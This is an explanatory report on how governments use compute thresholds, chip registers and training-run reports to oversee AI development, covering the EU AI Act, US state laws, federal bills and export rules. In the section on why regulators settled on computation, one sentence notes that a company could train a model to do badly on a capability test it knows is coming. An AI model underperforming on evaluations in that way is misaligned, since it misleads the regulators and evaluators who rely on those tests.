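# What compute registration and training-run reports can and cannot show about AI development

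## What compute is and why governments ask about it

Compute, short for computing power, is the AI industry's word for both the machines that train and run AI models and the amount of arithmetic those machines perform. Governments have begun to regulate it since 2023. In October of that year, the United States ordered developers to notify the government of very large training runs, then withdrew the order when a new president took office. Developers who train models above a certain size must now notify the European Commission, and researchers and legislators have proposed similar duties for companies that own data centres. What officials can learn from these reports depends on which machines or which arithmetic the reports cover.

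### Chips, clusters and two units that look alike

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The common kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally a part for drawing images on a screen, and the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designs. A single chip does not get far with a large model, so developers link thousands of them by a fast network to work on one job. Such a group is a cluster. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe one of 20,000 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts before anyone has cooled it. For comparison, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported about 1.9 gigawatts across all the machines it used at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that estimates such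 quantities from company disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures.)

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it took. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, compares the FLOP total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

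Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week (604,800 seconds) at its peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP (19 followed by nineteen zeros). At that rate, 10,000 A100s would take a little over five weeks to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European reporting threshold, and about a year to complete one of 10²⁶, the threshold in the American order. In practice both runs take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40 per cent utilisation, meaning that the job achieves 40 per cent of peak speed, the five-week run would take about thirteen weeks.

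Some rules use both units. The American order covered runs above 10²⁶ operations and, separately, clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that speed threshold, running at full speed, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Two of them would prohibit runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and also cap hardware speed, one at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and the other at 10²⁰. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about three years at the lower cap and just under four months at the higher one.

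### From training run to product

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. The developer feeds in examples, and an algorithm measures the error in the model's output and slightly adjusts the parameters. This cycle repeats for weeks or months. A training run is one continuous job of this kind, or a series of jobs that the developer declares as one run. A model's training compute is the total number of computing operations used to train it.

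The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), divides AI development into stages. Staff first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model goes through billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and acquires broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning, where the algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product and releases it.

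The word "training" on a form can cover more or fewer of these stages. The Institute for Law and AI's article notes that estimates of training compute customarily count only the final pre-training run, excluding earlier test runs and post-training. European law counts more. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that leaving out post-training made little difference, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The largest share they knew of was about 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model. That reasoning now looks weaker, because Bengio and colleagues find that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

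Inference is the use of a finished model. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a product with hundreds of millions of users produces so many answers that their total can exceed the compute used for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computation in 2025 was roughly half inference and half research and development. The research and development half includes both the final training runs of released models and research compute, which covers experiments, discarded runs and AI systems doing research. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went on research and experiments. If that held in 2025, the final runs took less than a quarter of the company's total computation. Legal duties nonetheless apply only to training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no existing compute threshold that creates a duty about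 inference. Some inference also happens inside the company, where staff use models that have not been released or never will be. Outsiders know particularly little about this internal use.

### Why regulators settled on computation

Sastry and colleagues write that before the American order, only the companies knew the specifics of their largest training runs, and the government typically learned of a new model after its public announcement. Officials who want earlier notice need something they can observe, but most of what goes into a model is hard to observe. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is out. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Talented staff are hard to measure, and their civil liberties limit what a government can do. Chips are easier to observe because they are physical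 objects that somebody has to manufacture, house and supply with power. Chip capacity that one customer is using is also unavailable to others.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on four properties: how easily outsiders can detect it, how easily its holder can keep others from using it, how easily it can be counted, and how few suppliers control it. They rate data, algorithms and talent "medium" or lower on all four. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but Epoch AI has figures on the concentration of ownership. It calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

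These are reasons to watch hardware. Heim and Koessler, and later the Institute for Law and AI, argue for using the size of the training run itself, and they list nearly identical advantages. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computation. The total is a single number that means much the same on any hardware. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and they already do, because they have to budget for runs that occupy tens of thousands of chips. The total also rises with cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, at a price they call rather optimistic, so a high threshold would exempt universities and small firms.

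The remaining advantage is that training compute correlates with capability. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have found between the amount of compute used in training and the resulting model's error. Heim and Koessler call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates only loosely with error, error with capability, and capability with risk. They still defend it as a first filter.

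*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* acknowledges that capability tests come closer than compute to measuring what a regulator cares about. But testers need a model to test, they have no standard method, and a company could train a model to do badly on a test it knows is coming. A count of operations is easy to obtain and available early. These advantages seem to justify using it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but they are a much weaker argument for basing anything else on it.

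The claim on both lists that outsiders can verify the count deserves more suspicion than the other advantages. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so somebody could reconstruct a total from their records. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no regime has set up an independent technical means of confirming that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its relevant runs. Sastry and colleagues write that computational power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", but this description fits a count of chips better than a count of the operations those chips performed.

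### Hardware registers, run reports and triggers

People run together three things that the 2023 American order happened to contain side by side.

Registering hardware means telling the government which chips or clusters exist, where they are, who owns them and how fast they are. Under the order, a company with a cluster above the speed threshold had to report its existence, location and total computing power. These records show how much computing capacity exists, but not what it is used for, and they may not identify who uses it. Epoch AI's public dataset *AI Chip Owners* covers only ownership, because most leading developers do not own the chips they use; OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

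A large stock of chips does not imply a large training run. Epoch AI measures stocks in "H100-equivalents", using each chip's peak speed to convert it into a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The conversion is rough because real performance depends on the job. Epoch AI estimates that a company with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time, but the company could also use all of that capacity to serve customers. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, while Epoch AI's central estimates for five leading developers add up to about 6 million. None of these totals comes from a government register. They indicate that most AI chips are probably used for something other than the work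 of those five developers.

A company reports a training run by giving notice that it is training, or plans to train, a model using a certain number of operations, measured in FLOP. Each report covers one run, no matter who owns the machines.

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a legal duty begins, and the duty often has nothing to do with computation. Developers above the American threshold also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and describe how they protected the model from theft. Developers above the European threshold must evaluate their models and report serious incidents. The EU's rules for online platforms similarly use a threshold of 45 million monthly users, though the user count does not describe what might be wrong with a platform. A rough figure is often enough to decide whether such duties apply.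 Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting is not critical, given that the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. An official who wants to compare two companies' runs, or forecast the next one, needs a more careful count.

### Declared, cross-checked, verified

The evidence for any of these figures can be stronger or weaker, as it can for income tax. The income a taxpayer reports on her return is declared, because the tax office has only her word for it. If the office compares that figure with a record from her bank or employer, it is cross-checked. If an auditor then examines her books and receipts, it is verified.

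The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Tax Gap* (2024) cites an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) finding that the accuracy of individuals' tax returns is closely tied to whether a third party reports the same income. Only 1 per cent of wages and similar income, which employers report and withhold tax from, was misreported in 2014–2016, according to *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, from CRFB, a Washington budget-policy group. Self-employed people account for the largest share of underreporting by individuals, and GAO wants more third-party reporting, especially on them.

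Audits also miss things. The IRS audits a random sample of returns to estimate how much individual income tax goes underreported. It estimated $145 billion a year based on what its examiners found, and $278 billion after correcting statistically for what they had probably overlooked. GAO adds that the IRS has not studied why the two estimates differ so much.

An AI developer who writes "3 × 10²⁵ FLOP" on a form has declared a figure. An official who compares it with the cloud company's bill for chip-hours has cross-checked it, but only in part, because chip-hours alone do not distinguish training from inference. Verification would require someone with technical access who can test the claim against the machines or the training records. OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from companies that keep their own books. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are more like the self-employed, because they work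 inside the companies that own the chips, so the record an official would check comes from the same corporate group as the declaration.

### The official's questions

Suppose an official is reviewing a form that declares one training run. Her questions have a natural order, because a mistake in an early answer makes the later ones unreliable.

1. What did the law oblige the developer to declare? A missing form may mean that no run took place, or only that the run fell outside the duty.
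2. What hardware exists, and who had the use of it?
3. How large was the run, and under which counting rule?
4. Is the declaration true and complete? A correct figure for one run is compatible with another run that nobody declared.
5. What does a run of that size imply about the model's abilities and risks?
6. What is missing from the form? Two runs of 10²⁵ FLOP can differ in their data, their training methods and the experiments that preceded them, and in what the company then did with the model.

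## What current laws require developers to report

To interpret a missing report, an official must first know whether the law required one. The European Union requires developers to submit a notice showing that their model passes the compute threshold. California uses a compute threshold to decide which developers have legal duties, but does not require them to report how much compute they used. The United States government required companies to report both training runs and clusters for almost fifteen months, and has not replaced that rule with another mandatory one.

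### The American order and the unfinished rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting requirements were based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. A company with a training run above 10²⁶ operations had to report its red-team results, its protections against theft, and who held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone with a copy can run). The threshold was lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

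The order required anyone who acquired or owned a qualifying computing cluster to report it, even if they trained nothing. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm note by Harned written while the order was in force, explains that a cluster qualified if it reached the order's speed threshold, stood in a single data centre and shared a network of 100 gigabits per second. Harned expected the single-site condition to cause problems because researchers were already learning to train one model across several sites.

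The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Officials could have used those reports to cross-check some of what developers declared.

The order did not specify what a company should file or how often. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring companies to notify it every quarter if they had carried out a training run or acquired a cluster above the order's thresholds, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions about the company's training plans, security, model weights and safety tests, and the company would have thirty days to reply. A company that had reported once would also have had to file for each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to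 report. No law now in force requires developers to file such a confirmation for training runs.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began. A more recent Trump order sets up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models", the industry's term for the most advanced ones. According to a comparison of state laws on the legal site Mondaq, that order sets no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count.

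### The European Union

The EU's AI Act uses two training-compute thresholds for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The provider, the Act's term for the company that puts the model on the European market, must keep documentation on it. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and also requires the provider to test it, protect it and report on it. Summaries sometimes confuse the two thresholds. Mondaq, for example, gives 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models.

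Providers must notify the Commission only about models that meet the higher threshold. Article 52 gives them two weeks from when a model meets the threshold or when they know it will. They will usually know beforehand, and the guidelines expect them to estimate training compute before the main pre-training run begins. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means including an estimate of its training compute. The provider can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can accept or reject that argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Outsiders do not see this correspondence, but the Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

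The technical documentation is more detailed, and Annex XI of the Act lists its minimum contents. The provider must describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, release date and licence. It must also explain the training methods and main design choices, what kind of data it used, where the data came from, and how it selected and cleaned them. It must state the computation used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time and the energy consumption. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must add its evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing.

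The provider must keep this file current but has to hand it over only when the AI Office (the Commission's unit for such models) or a national authority asks for it. Officials who don't request it have only the information in the notice. The provider must also publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty depends on the definition of "serious incident". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* suggests that uncertainty about the definition's scope may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software.

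The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine providers for neglecting them only since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing file for an older model in late 2026 is not necessarily a breach.

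### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and takes on most of the act's duties.

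Much of what a frontier developer must publish is basic product information. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must post a transparency report giving the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The large developer must also publish its safety framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within thirty days.

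Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within fifteen days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests, but from January 2027 the office will give legislators and the governor a yearly anonymised, aggregated account of the incidents.

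A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. It does not have to send the full version to the state.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but only from a large frontier developer. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has less than $500 million in revenue must publish a transparency report, but it faces no fine under the penalty clause if it doesn't.

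### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 that was rather different from California's law, then replaced the text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert for lawyers. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word and requires the same seven items and extra summaries from large developers. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for violations after the first. Universities in the state are exempt for academic research.

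New York also requires large frontier developers to register. From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts, and its owners. A private company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or who held one in the preceding five years. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes materially. It pays a share of the office's costs, and $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

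The register lists companies, and its form has no field for models, chips or training runs. The form may later include them, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and another clause of the act lets the office consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. California's act gives the Office of Emergency Services no such general power.

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, repeats California's items for the transparency report and requires the summaries in a machine-readable format. Developers must report incidents to the Illinois Emergency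 Management Agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. They must also send internal-use summaries to the agency. From January 2027, large developers must have a disclosure statement on file. The clause requiring it opens in nearly the same words as New York's and lets the agency prescribe the statement's form and the information it must include.

Two of the Illinois duties start a year later, in January 2028. Developers must then publish a safety framework and have an independent third party audit them every year. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The auditor checks compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports and may see all the materials reasonably necessary to do so. An auditor would presumably have to see which models exceed 10²⁶ operations to check that the developer has published a report for every frontier model. If so, auditors will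 be the first outsiders entitled under these state laws to see developers' compute calculations.

### The number that developers do not have to file

None of the three states requires developers to include the compute figure in their transparency reports. In the California and New York acts, 10²⁶ operations appears only once, to define a frontier model, and Illinois uses it the same way. The developer adds up its own operations, decides whether the law applies to the model, and keeps the total to itself.

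Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which makes the model a frontier model in all three states. If the developer's engineers mistakenly leave out half of the reinforcement learning, they get exactly 10²⁶. The laws apply only to models above that number, so the developer concludes that it has no obligations under them, and no official receives a figure that would expose the mistake. In Europe, both the correct and the mistaken totals are at least ten times the threshold, so the developer should have notified the Commission.

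Outsiders can't easily tell which models the state laws cover. A published transparency report doesn't show that a model is large enough to be covered, because developers also issue system cards (technical descriptions that accompany a release) for smaller models, and all three states accept a system card as the report. A missing report may mean that the model is too small, that the developer is breaking the law, or that the developer has kept the model in-house, since the report is due only when a third party gets access for a purpose other than developing or evaluating the model.

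New York's public list will help a little. A company on it has presumably concluded that it is a large frontier developer, meaning it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above 10²⁶ operations. The list will not show which models qualify or how many there are. It will also omit any developer below the revenue line, however large its model. The total number of covered models can only be estimated. Mondaq puts it at "a handful" today and cites analysts who project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

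From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of which developers and models it covers. Among other things, the department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a person or model is covered. It must also aim for definitions that are simple and that a developer can apply before training starts. A compute threshold works reasonably well for developers applying it before training, but outsiders will have difficulty verifying who meets it as long as nobody files the compute figure.

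In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws, Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere also treat coverage as unsettled (Ziosi 2026). They list which companies the laws should cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. The title refers to an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while public bodies check their claims, but California so far trusts companies to decide whether they are covered without checking their decisions.

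One argument for leaving the figure out is that these laws are mainly about safety practices, for which it only matters whether a model is above the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and elsewhere, that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Exact figures could also give competitors information about a developer's methods and costs. But a statement that a model is above 10²⁶ operations would reveal very little and would still answer the outsider's question. The states could also have collected the exact figure confidentially, as they do with internal-use summaries. An attorney general who wants to fine a developer for a missing report must first show that the model was large enough to require one, using evidence that the developer never had to submit. A whistleblower might supply that evidence, and SB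 53 protects employees in safety roles who report violations.

### China

Chinese law requires companies to file with the authorities before they offer many AI services to the public, regardless of the model's size. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. Under rules from 2022, the filing covers the provider's name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. During an inspection, officials can also require the provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, the labelling rules, and how the algorithm works.

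Neither set of Chinese measures contains a compute threshold or a field for training compute. Officials may still ask about it, because local offices of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, use application forms more detailed than the measures. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the process, so outsiders can see that a service exists and who runs it. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

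### The regimes side by side

In the table, "no" means the law does not require developers to report the item separately. "On request" means the developer must supply the information if the authority asks. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule would have covered the same items as the order in the first row.

| Regime | Chips | Clusters | Run size | Data | Methods | Test results | Internal use | Incidents |
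|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | No | Government: location and total speed | Government: notice of runs above the threshold | No | No | Government: red-team results | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Commission: estimate with the notice; figure on request | Public summary; detail on request | On request | On request | No | AI Office, without undue delay |
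| California SB 53 | No | No | No | No (a separate state law requires public documentation) | No | Public summaries, large developers | State, in confidence | State, 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | No | No, but the office may add fields | No | No | Public summaries, large developers | State, in confidence | State, 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | No | No | Not in the transparency report | No | No | Public summaries, large developers | State, in confidence | State, 72 hours |
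| China's 2022 and 2023 measures | No | No | No | On request | On request | Government: security assessment | No | Government: illegal content |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | No | No | No | No | Public report | Commerce, in confidence | Commerce, 72 hours |

None of the measures in the table requires developers to report chips, and the only one that covered clusters was an order that is no longer in force. Any information officials now get about hardware therefore comes from other sources.

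### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would turn the state model into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred on 23 July to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the science committee. As of September, the record showed no further action.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds two higher tiers. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the past 36 months. The figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. The spending test would cover a company that trains enormous models with investors' money but has few sales. Such a company can fall outside the "large" tier in the state laws.

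Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Frontier developers would publish a transparency report on release and would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Any theft of model weights would count as an incident, whereas the states count such a theft only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Large developers would register, undergo a yearly audit and send quarterly summaries on internal use. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to their records, staff and systems. The organisation would report at least every six months.

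Like the state laws, the bill does not require transparency reports to include training compute. Its registration form requires nearly the same details as New York's (names, addresses, owners and contacts). The bill improves on the state laws in one respect, by requiring developers who redact a published document to send the Under Secretary the full version. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so Congress would have to act if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

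The bill would also preempt state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). New York could then lose its power to add a compute field by regulation, and the summary describes the Under Secretary's own rulemaking authority as "narrow". In the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi, who had not yet read the full bill, objects that nobody might be left to enforce the law if the Under Secretary is uninterested. The bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports and sue for penalties, but the Under Secretary would write the regulations for opting in.

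CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October 2026, describes a rival draft from Anthropic that would require developers to test frontier models, disclose the findings and submit to independent evaluators. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The draft, as reported, includes no duty to disclose compute or hardware. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Like that act, Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's. When the report appeared, Congress had passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the November midterm elections.

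## What a register of chips and data centres shows

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, is a record of a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. According to the record, the site holds four kinds of Google's TPU chips, which together are about as fast as 199,000 Nvidia H100s. The computing equipment can draw 237 megawatts, and the site cost about $9 billion. Google owns the chips. The record lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this entry "speculative".

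A complete entry in a hardware register would give the model and number of the chips, their owner, the site, the speed of the network linking the chips, the power supply and the company that uses the machines. The model and number of the chips determine how fast the site can compute. Network speed determines whether the chips can work together on one AI model, and the power supply limits how many can run at once. No American authority collects all of this, so an official has to piece an entry together from sales records, cloud companies' customer files, permits, satellite images and signals from the chips.

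### How much training a stock of chips allows

Suppose the register lists a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Each chip performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster's peak speed is about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and takes roughly 30 days to complete 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws. It would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ in about three days.

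Over a year, the same cluster could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. That is enough for one run twelve times the state threshold, a dozen runs at that threshold, or more than a hundred at the European one. The official can use the register to put an upper bound on what the company could have trained with those chips, but can't tell from it which of these runs happened, if any.

The bound assumes that the engineers achieved 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed. An official who wants a figure that nobody could exceed has to use the peak speed itself, which gives 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations a year. The peak also depends on the number format. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the H100's peak at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice the 16-bit rate, and adds that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, as far as its researchers know. The cluster of 100,000 chips is just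 below the speed threshold in the revoked American order if its speed is counted in 16-bit operations, but nearly twice the threshold if it is counted in 8-bit operations.

A chip runs faster on numbers with fewer bits, so US export officials use a score called total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

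Companies rarely get near the bound, because they also use the same chips to serve customers and run experiments, and some chips sit idle at times. If final training runs take less than a quarter of a company's computation, as Epoch AI's estimates suggested for OpenAI, the bound is more than four times too high. The chips in Omaha, treated as 199,000 H100s, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. The register's entry for the site would be the same if they spent the whole year serving Google's customers instead.

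The bound can also be too low if the official knows about only some of the hardware. A developer may own one cluster and rent three more, and one training run may use several of them. Training normally needs fast links between chips, because they have to exchange results after every parameter adjustment. Harned doubted that the American order's single-site condition would last. He pointed to DiPaCo, a Google method in which separate groups of chips train parts of a model and exchange results much less often. He wrote in 2024 that such work "might permit" frontier training without a reportable cluster, though nobody had yet used the method at that scale.

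A single-site definition can miss computing power that is split between campuses. If two campuses each hold 60,000 H100s, each has a peak speed of about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is below the order's threshold of 10²⁰, but their combined speed exceeds it. SB 1047, a failed California bill from 2024, used the same speed and network thresholds as the order but, as Harned notes, did not require the machines to be in one data centre.

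The Commerce Department has since moved in the same direction. In November 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued export controls that count computing capacity across "linked data centers". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that these include digitally linked sites that share workloads, even without a physical connection. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says they also include sites that replicate data as a unified whole. This definition better describes how companies can train models, but it is harder for outsiders to apply because a satellite image of two campuses doesn't show whether they share work. Cloud companies also balance ordinary customer traffic between sites, so the wider definition may add together machines that could not train one model efficiently. A register would need the speed of the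 links to separate these cases, and no current American rule seems to require companies to report it.

### Sales records and export licences

The November rule also created the closest thing the United States has to a chip register. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product name, its TPP score, the quantity and the date.

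An official could use those fields to calculate the peak speed of a shipment, but not to learn the network speed or power supply where the chips will be installed. The report also describes the day of the sale, and the buyer may take months to install the chips.

Licence applications are another source. In January 2026 BIS began to review exports of certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A lawful sale of those chips to a Chinese company should therefore leave a licence application on record. Much of the rest of the world has fewer such records than it would have had under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have extended the licence requirement worldwide. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded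 it in the November rule. Most shipments to Europe need no licence.

These are export rules, so they don't cover a chip that an American company buys and installs in Texas. An official in Washington may find it easier to get sales records for a data centre in Malaysia than for the American sites where companies train many of the largest models.

### Cloud customers

Cloud companies know who their customers are, or at least who pays the bill. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American providers to report some of this information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains that providers and their foreign resellers would have had to identify their foreign customers and report transactions with foreigners that could result in the training of a large AI model. (KYC stands for "know your customer", the identity checks banks carry out, and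 IaaS for "infrastructure as a service", the renting of servers and storage.)

Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that the proposal drew on two executive orders, one from January 2021 on malicious cyber activity and the 2023 order on AI. BIS presented the rule mainly as a way to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place. BIS does not appear to have finalised either half of the proposal. Even if it had, officials would have learned nothing about American tenants, because both duties concerned only foreigners.

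Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 H100s, which matches the H100's score of 15,800. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than a year to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years for 10²⁶. The rule therefore produces customer records at a scale far below any compute threshold for frontier models.

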